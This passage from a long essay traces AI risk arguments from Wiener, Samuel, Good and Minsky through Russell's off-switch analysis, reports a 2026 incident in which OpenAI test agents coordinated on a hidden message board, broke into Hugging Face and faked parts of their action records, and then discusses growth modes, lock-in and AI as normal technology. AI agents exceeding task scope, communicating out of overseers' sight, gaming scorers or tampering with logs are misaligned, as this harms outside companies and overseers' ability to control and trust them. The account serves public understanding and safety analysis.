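The fourth step is difficult because people are bad at stating what they want. Wiener often illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an article Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949. In it, he already used the story and wrote that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He also feared that a machine directing a war might win by its scoring rules even if the country did not survive.

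Wiener did not think obedience offered an easy way to keep people in control. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". A machine must use its own judgement to correct a foolish order, and that judgement may differ from its owner's.

His argument depends on mistakes being hard to undo. If a machine prints a wrong answer in a thousandth of a second, someone can still spend a week checking it. The danger is much greater when the machine acts on its answer by launching a missile, moving money or sending commands to other computers.

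### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the draughts program, replied in *Science* later the same year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them using the programmer's rules. Samuel accepted that a program might one day rewrite its own rules or design another machine, but said it would do so only because somebody had instructed it how to proceed.

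Samuel's own program is a good test of this reply. He wrote its learning procedure, but the program adjusted how much weight to give different features of the board by playing games. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. Everything the program did followed from what Samuel had put in, but he could not have predicted its moves, because then he could have played as well as it did.

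Modern neural networks widen this gap. Developers choose the data and the training method, but training sets billions of numbers that nobody has chosen individually. Samuel's claim remains true if "put in" covers every consequence of the training, including those that no one foresaw. But the claim then isn't reassuring, because those unforeseen consequences were what worried Wiener. Samuel argued well against the idea that machines could develop a will of their own, but Wiener's argument didn't depend on that idea.

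The subsidiary intentions that Samuel allowed are enough to cause trouble. A program that is trying to win at draughts will usually try to keep its pieces, although nobody told it to value them. Similarly, a machine trying to finish a job could have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

### Good's condition and Minsky's servants

In 1965, I. J. Good set the condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This makes more sense as a plan for controlling later machines with the first one's help than for controlling the first one itself, because people could trust its advice about control only if they already had some control over it. The plan would still depend on the first machine being docile.

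Good had raised this worry earlier. In 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why people couldn't just rely on the power switch. A machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It would need no force at first, because people would keep accepting its reasonable advice. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians.

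I. J. Good became gloomier with age. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, writing about himself in 1998, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

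In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names*, Marvin Minsky warned that it is always dangerous to stop trying to understand how our wishes will be carried out. The more freedom we give our servants to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may discover too late that they misinterpreted our goals. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to increase their own power. We would be tempted to build them partly because they would save us the effort of working out what we want.

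Russell and Norvig credit Minsky with a more extreme example. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

### Russell's argument about objectives

Russell has turned these warnings into a general argument. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Catastrophe then requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to be conscious, dislike anyone or invent its own goal. It may also act to prevent people from interfering, since interference would make the objective harder to achieve.

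Suppose a machine controls a dam and has to produce as much electricity as possible, but nobody has told it about a fishing village downstream. A weak machine might change the flow slightly and do the village little harm. A much better one might find that the best schedule leaves the river dry for weeks. The same omission can cause more damage as the machine becomes more competent.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, as he and his colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, a robot may be considering an action that will be worth either +10 or −10 to its owner. It can go ahead, or it can propose the action and let the owner stop it. If the owner stops it, the value is 0.

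| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Value of asking an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the robot is 60% sure it is right, it does better by asking, even if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. If it is 99% sure, it does better by ignoring an owner who is wrong one time in ten. In this example, the robot should defer only while the owner makes fewer mistakes than it does. Ignoring the owner is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but disastrous if it is confidently wrong about what people value. The remedy therefore works best when machines know less than people. Russell acknowledges that much research remains, including on how to learn preferences from people who often act irrationally.

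### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in practice nobody gives an untested system control of something important. A robot that took "get paperclips as quickly as possible" literally might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control without giving systems perfect objectives, by limiting what the systems can access, monitoring them and adding safeguards, as people already do with other software.

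In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned whether most objectives would lead a machine to seek power. He used decision theory to work out what an ideally rational machine would do if its desires were picked at random. He found some bias towards keeping its desires unchanged, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. But developers train systems to finish difficult tasks rather than picking their desires at random, and access to more computers and information helps with many such tasks.

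In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task repeatedly and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied between attempts. A machine that consistently pursued the wrong goal should make mostly recurring errors, but the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that varied. This suggests that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad objective. That is some reassurance about takeover, though such accidents can also kill people.

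### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Researchers from two safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

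OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Each agent was told to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents can't break into 30–40% of the targets by the intended route. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

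| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the resulting message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff trace unusual activity to a test, but advise that it need not stop |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI repairs the store after an outage, which also deletes the messages |
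| July 7–8 | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

About 1,200 agents used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, along with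 limited internal data.

The agents gained nothing by it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted weakness. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

### What investigators inferred about motive

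The investigators relied mainly on the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works. These notes are the best evidence available, but they may leave out some of the causes of a model's behaviour.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test and did not know they were hacking. METR later studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found a different main motive. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts. Many agents had more than one interest: 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records, and 66 in access or passwords that might be useful more generally. An AI system made these classifications and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

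The agents often knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered the email manipulative. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

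The deception METR found was mostly aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in faking small parts of them. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. Some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. One of the research model's training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. OpenAI had also trained agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes they extended this habit to situations where it had not allowed them to communicate. The agents also rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on reasoning drove most of the incident.

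### From these agents to more capable ones

The break-in supports Russell's central point, since the agents did serious harm without malice while trying to pass a test. But it doesn't fit the story of the foolish genie, because the instructions were clear and many agents understood them. The break-in happened because training had made passing the test matter more to the agents' behaviour than following its rules. Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" therefore has to include whatever training rewards, which developers may not know. In Samuel's sense, OpenAI had put that whole purpose into the agents, although nobody there had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

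Agents took about a day to get from the first working passwords to Hugging Face's internal systems, but people had time to intervene and missed the chance. OpenAI had had warnings since May, and its own tests suggest that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If people made the same mistakes with faster and more capable agents, they would have less time to intervene.

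The case is partly encouraging for Narayanan and Kapoor. As they would expect, the model failed during testing and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. But the test harmed another company, so testing a dangerous system before giving it responsibility is safe only if the test can contain it. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and one of them can share a discovery with all the others.

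Some of the agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to gather information for others, so they didn't behave much like machines bent on survival. But they did collect passwords and access well beyond what their tasks required, which Gallow's result gives little reason to expect. They also misunderstood the scorer, got in each other's way and spent days on plans that failed. Yet hundreds of them kept working towards the same goal, so a group of agents can do coordinated harm even when they are quite confused.

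None of this comes close to machines taking control in Turing's sense. The agents acted to raise their score on a test, and there is no sign of plans for the world beyond it. The investigation did not cover whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so the problem isn't confined to one research model. But most of the detailed evidence still comes from this case.

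More capable models might make fewer such mistakes, because they would recognise an impossible task sooner and better understand what people want. But they might also be better at hiding their actions. Investigators could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents of July 2026 left long records in which they openly discussed cheating.

Even so, the records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had to give most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They were already relying on Good's condition, that the machine be docile enough to help people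 control it, without being able to check whether it was met.

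## How one technology could alter the long-run course of civilisation

Human-level machines could affect history for centuries, whether or not people stay in control of them. Changing the course of civilisation may mean that history speeds up, that it changes direction, or that one outcome becomes permanent.

South Korea's industrialisation is an example of speeding up. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1991, Britain took 58 years from 1780 to double its output per person, while South Korea took 11 years from 1966. Korea built factories, schools and cities much as other industrial countries had done, but about five times as fast.

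The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru changed the course of history. In the sixteenth century, ocean-going ships brought soldiers and smallpox to the Aztec and Inca empires. Both states collapsed, and the survivors had to live under Spain's laws and religion.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether people today can affect the very distant future, the philosopher William MacAskill uses the Cathars as an example of permanent change. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against this Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe for good. But the Church could not make Catholic unity permanent, and the Reformation split western Christianity less than two centuries later. It has always been much easier to destroy something permanently than to keep something the same, and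 some researchers think AI could change that.

### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known argument that history could suddenly speed up comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of economic history into a few long periods, or modes. In each mode, output doubles at a fixed interval.

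Hanson used estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived them mainly from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so De Long could infer output per person from how fast the population grew. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points.

Hanson then combined an old economy, x, and a new one, y, into total output with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a = 1, the two add up. A large a makes the switch to the faster economy sudden, while an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that the change to farming was sudden because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

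| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next speed-up were as large as one of these three speed-ups, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would double more than 22 times in a year, growing several millionfold. In May 2000 Hanson wrote that some very dramatic change within a century was hard to escape if one took the model seriously. By December Hanson was more cautious, saying the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

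Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) explains why human-level machines could start such a mode. Wages made up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human labour would affect almost everything. An improvement in one sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. Firms could also build machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing was falling much faster than the economy was growing, and wider use of computers would speed up their improvement. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this argument doesn't require machines to become more intelligent than people.

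The article's figures are slightly inconsistent. Hanson says output doubles about every 15 years and growth could speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, which would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. But he estimates a week to a month, which better fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier model.

### How well the growth modes fit

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its doubling time of 6.4 years was about right, but it placed the change to industry forty years too late. Hanson concluded that his models were less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

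Hanson's preferred model has also done badly since he published it. It implies that output should have grown by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, and doubled in about 13 years. Doubling took 19 years, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Hanson's dates for the next mode also depend heavily on how he counts doublings. If industry raised world output by as many doublings as foraging or farming did, a new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while the comparison with brains gives 2072. If he instead counts how many times each mode itself doubled while dominant, foraging and farming give 2067 and 2075, and brains give 2120.

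The early data are very weak. Hanson has only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, an average of one every 230,000 years. Nobody knows whether growth was steady, and the geneticists said only that they could not rule it out. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2023) argues that many later population figures, from a reference book that De Long also relied on, are little more than guesses. Since the early output figures are derived from population, they can't show whether foragers in one period lived much better than those in another.

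Even a large error in the early data would not change Hanson's conclusion much. If 100,000 people had been alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, the foraging economy would have doubled about every 376,000 years. The largest past speed-up would then be about 410 times, and the shortest forecast for the next doubling time would fall from 1.3 weeks to 0.8 weeks. A bigger problem is that Hanson has only two changes from one type of economy to another to work from, plus a comparison with brain size, which measures something else.

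The same history also fits a smooth curve. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modelled growth as speeding up with the size of the economy, because more people and more output lead to more inventions. In his best estimate, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster. Farming and industry are only small deviations from this curve. On this view, no single technology changes the course of history, and AI would be the latest way for growth to speed up.

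In Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. He knows this is physically impossible, and suggests that output may instead increase greatly or that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. Earlier curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted an infinite human population on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. American output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which is also hard to reconcile with constant acceleration.

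Other economists doubt that growth is even exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but only about 1% a year after fifty years. In Philippon's account, the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than exponential growth. Productivity is only one part of total output, so these results don't refute Hanson. But they suggest that a great technology can raise growth for a century without making it a hundred times faster.

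Hanson's history is a good reason not to assume that growth will always stay near 3% a year. But a doubling time of two weeks is far too precise a conclusion to draw from three cases.

### A century of progress in a decade

Other researchers expect a smaller speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. According to a summary from Forethought, the research group that published the paper, the amount of mental work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year.

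MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. In a post about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say their conclusion would hold even if companies soon stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly than they do now, as long as AI could meaningfully substitute for human researchers. A rough calculation shows why. If human research effort grows by 4% a year, it will be about fifty times as large after a century. Achieving the same growth in ten years would take an increase of just under 50% a year, far less than twentyfold.

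Fifty times the research effort doesn't always produce the same discoveries in a tenth of the time. A medical trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, and a particle accelerator takes years to build. Progress would probably speed up most in mathematics and software, where researchers need few physical experiments.

Institutions might not speed up much even if technology does. The first atomic test took place in July 1945, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. If weapons had developed ten times as fast while diplomats worked at their usual pace, the world would have gone through about 250 years' worth of weapons development before the treaty. Faster progress could also change the direction of history. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a decade of such rapid progress to bring several decisions that are hard to reverse, including how to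 prevent new weapons of mass destruction and how to treat digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over from people as the bearers of culture. He argued roughly as follows:

1. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next.
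2. People added culture, which they pass on through speech, imitation and writing, and which changes much faster than genes do.
3. Culture has so far needed human beings to maintain it. Machines that could do everything people do could maintain and extend it without them.
4. Such machines would improve faster than human bodies and brains, and would eventually outcompete people.

Moravec compared this with a theory of the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, in which the first living things were clay crystals. Carbon-based molecules began as useful parts of the crystals and later took over from them. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children and expected them to work for people for a while before becoming independent. He also thought people might join them. In one of his scenarios, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation while the patient stays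 awake.

Today's language models match part of this description. They learn from a large share of what people have written, and they can explain, translate and imitate it. But people still maintain the data centres and decide what the models are for, so step 3 has not happened.

Moravec's scenario raises the question of whether a civilisation of machines would still be ours. One objection is that the machines might feel nothing. They could preserve every symphony and write new ones, but nobody would enjoy them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a world full of economic and technological wonders with no one left to benefit from them. We have no reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so people might have to decide whether to hand over to them without knowing if they are conscious.

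Moravec's reliance on competition is also a problem. If machines that copy themselves fastest replace all the others, those that spend resources on history or music are at a disadvantage. The survivors might then descend from human culture but keep little of it, much as people descend from fish. The comparison with children assumes too much, because parents usually have years to bring up their children and do not expect to die out as a result of having them.

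Joining the machines doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the surgeon had scanned the brain without destroying it. The patient would still be lying on the table while the copy walked away, and would hardly think the copy made it safe to die. Moravec replied that a person is a pattern, not a particular body, so whatever preserves the pattern preserves the person. Even if he was wrong, copies could still carry on human culture, which doesn't require them to be the same individuals.

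In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that if AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. We therefore have to judge what that civilisation would value before calling it worse than a human future, because the claim that some civilisation is better than none doesn't distinguish the two. Most people would readily make that judgement, but the need for it also counts against Moravec, who can't show that civilisation continues merely by showing that something complex does.

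### How machines could make an outcome permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The world may keep changing afterwards, but within much narrower limits.

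Institutions have usually changed because leaders die, their successors want something else, and rivals or unexpected events upset their plans. Finnveden and his co-authors think AGI could remove each of these causes. MacAskill illustrates their argument with a government that wants to enforce a constitution forever. It would need the following:

1. Developers can build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
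2. The government gives the AGI enough power to do so, for instance by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. The government stores exact copies in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it regularly restarts the original to check that they still have the same goals.
5. No outside power can overthrow the arrangement.

The fourth step has no human equivalent. MacAskill compares it to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

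The fifth does not require a world government. Two countries could put AGIs in charge of enforcing a treaty, if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to trust them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every country keeps what it has. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems, so whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely.

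For even odds of lasting a million years, an institution can have no more than about a 0.007% chance of failing in any one century. With a 1% chance, it would have even odds of lasting only about 6,900 years. Copying the institution greatly reduces the risk from accidents. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a century, and the survivors replace any that are lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 1 in 10²⁰. But this assumes that the losses are independent, and copying does not protect against a fault that every copy shares, such as a security hole or a badly written clause.

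### What would break the lock

Premise 1 is the most doubtful today. Developers can't yet reliably give a machine exactly the goals they want, as OpenAI found when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If they never learn to, nobody could lock in a constitution on purpose, but a powerful machine might then lock in goals that nobody chose.

Restarting the original may also be less reliable than it sounds. Suppose an AGI built in 2040 has to rule on a dispute in the year 3000. It first needs to learn about nearly a thousand years of new technology, law and language. Whoever teaches it can influence its ruling, and the learning may change its goals. It has to learn enough to understand the case, but if it learns a great deal, it is no longer quite the original. Exact copying preserves the machine's original goals but doesn't settle how they apply to a world its designers never imagined.

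Unexpected events could also end the lock-in. MacAskill answers that civilisation may reach "technological maturity", when it has discovered essentially everything there is to discover and new inventions can no longer threaten the power of the people in charge. Nobody knows whether such a point exists. If Vernor Vinge was right that people can't foresee what greater intelligences will do, the founders also couldn't rule out their successors finding a way to end the lock-in.

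The founders would not need a perfect system at the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who can hold power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. This works only if the chance of losing power falls fast enough from one stage to the next. If it stays at 10% per stage, they have only a 35% chance of still being in charge after ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and they are certain to lose power eventually. If it instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill gives good reasons why each stage might be safer than the last, but no evidence about how much safer.

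People would also have to want such a system. MacAskill points out that rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs, and that rulers who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to stay in power. This makes an attempt quite likely if the technology exists. But a ruler could still change their mind. The American founders, whose values MacAskill suggests might last a very long time, included a procedure for amending the constitution. That procedure is part of what has lasted for 250 years, and later generations used it to abolish slavery.

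### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the discussion starts from the wrong picture of AI, and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people should expect it to transform society as electricity did, over decades and through ordinary institutions. In a follow-up essay in September 2025, they stressed that a normal technology can still be as important as electricity or the internet.

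Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and using those products. Each step takes time, and a breakthrough in methods doesn't automatically speed up the other two. American factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained the staff.

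Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested the program, it missed about two thirds of the cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to improve them slowly in the real world. Good scores on professional exams do little to speed up adoption, since a lawyer's work is very different from the bar exam.

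Their follow-up essay uses more recent evidence. OpenAI had offered models that reason at length before answering for almost a year, but according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of free users and about 7% of Plus subscribers used them on any given day. The product's design may have caused some of the delay, because use rose once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Still, a new ability can be available for months before most people use it.

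Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power would apply even if AI progressed very quickly. Power, the capacity to change the world, depends on intelligence but also on tools, money, legal authority and other people's cooperation. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, who had much the same brains, because they have better technology and institutions. AI adds to that technology, and people can use it to defend themselves against other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising machines, just as a crane operator controls a machine much stronger than any person.

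If they are right, Hanson's sudden new growth mode is unlikely, since an economy can't double every few weeks while hospitals and ministries take decades to change. Lock-in would also be harder, because no single machine or government would get far enough ahead of everyone else. However, they don't rule out a dictator using AI to stay in power, or very large effects after a century.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

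Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by pointing out that many doctors and lawyers had started using ordinary chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Electricity required new wiring and machines, whereas anyone with a phone could use a chatbot on the day it came out. This is a good objection to comparing the speed of adoption, but a weaker one to the factory example, since a doctor who consults a chatbot hasn't reorganised the hospital.

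Another reply is that advanced machines could avoid slow institutions. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a writer who doubts that AI will transform the world in the next few years imagines 10,000 robots landing on Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt, in 2055. They face no planning delays there and take no one's job. Their number doubles every year at first, and later every six months. By 2075 there are ten trillion robots, along with ten trillion digital minds doing research.

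The sums are right, and the example shows that a slow start matters little if doubling continues. But it assumes that the robots can make every part they need, including computer chips, which today require suppliers around the world. A company or government would also have to approve a trillion-dollar mission and then leave the robots alone. The institutions could therefore still stop the mission at the beginning, though perhaps not later.

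The analogy with a crane operator may also mislead, because a crane doesn't make plans or act faster than its operator can follow. Competition may push companies and armies to give machines more authority than anyone can supervise, since those who insist on checking every decision would fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who give up control also face failures, liability and regulation, at least in markets where customers and courts can see what went wrong. This argument is much less reassuring about secret military projects.

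The two sides narrowed their disagreement in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with several people who wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own research. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagree about how likely that is. The comparison with electricity is therefore mainly an argument about the years before human-level machines, and a weaker one about the years after.

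### What to look for

Some observations would help to decide between these views, although a single year of fast growth or a popular new product would prove little.

| Question | Evidence for a sudden or permanent change | Evidence for a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Does growth speed up? | World output grows faster for several years than at any time since 1960, and not because of recovery from a slump | Growth stays near 3% a year long after machines can do most mental work |
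| Does research speed up in practice? | Drugs and materials get from discovery to everyday use several times faster | Papers and patents multiply, but the time to everyday use hardly changes |
| Do organisations change quickly? | New firms run almost entirely by machines displace established ones within a few years | Firms take decades to reorganise, and people still make the main decisions |
| Do machines become independent? | Machines control property and resources, and people can no longer take these back | People can still replace the machines, and do so when they fail |
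| Can goals stay fixed? | AI systems keep the same goals after long periods of further learning, and inspectors can verify this | Goals drift with further learning, or nobody can reliably check them |

Hanson's theory would be fairly easy to test once a new mode had begun. He notes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that each past transition took less time than the old economy needed to double, so the next one should take less than about 15 years. In his *Spectrum* article, he expected output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, if the change was as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Several decades of ordinary growth with human-level machines would be strong evidence against the theory.

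Lock-in is harder to test in time. Nobody can observe a million years of stability, and a government that has ruled for 30 years with the help of AI might still fall the next year. The best early evidence would come from testing the argument's individual premises, especially whether developers can set a machine's goals and whether outsiders can verify them. Techniques for setting and verifying goals would also help people keep machines under control, so progress on safety could unfortunately make deliberate lock-in easier.

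## The 1972 poll and the Villa Serbelloni meeting

The warnings of Wiener, Good and Minsky don't show how many of their colleagues agreed. The earliest known evidence on this is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had broken codes with Good during the war, published the results in *Nature* in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (Michie, 1973). Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on human-level machines until 2005.

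### What the 67 computer scientists expected

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will a computing system show intelligence at adult human level? | 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later |
| What would success do to human intellectual and cultural life? | Most expected it to be enhanced, not to atrophy |
| How great is the risk that intelligent machines will eventually take over human affairs? | About half of those who answered said "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming" |

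The percentages in the first row add up to 101 because of rounding. The poll also asked when the research would benefit industry, and when it and brain science would start to help each other.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer to the first question at fifty years, or 2022. Respondents apparently had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years might have chosen 50. If the middle group's true expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Both dates are much later than Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980.

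The poll is probably a better guide to opinion in the field than the famous predictions. Grace points out that people who make public statements tend to be more optimistic, and that a large collection of AI predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980. Still, more than a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines by 1992, and nearly six in ten by 2022.
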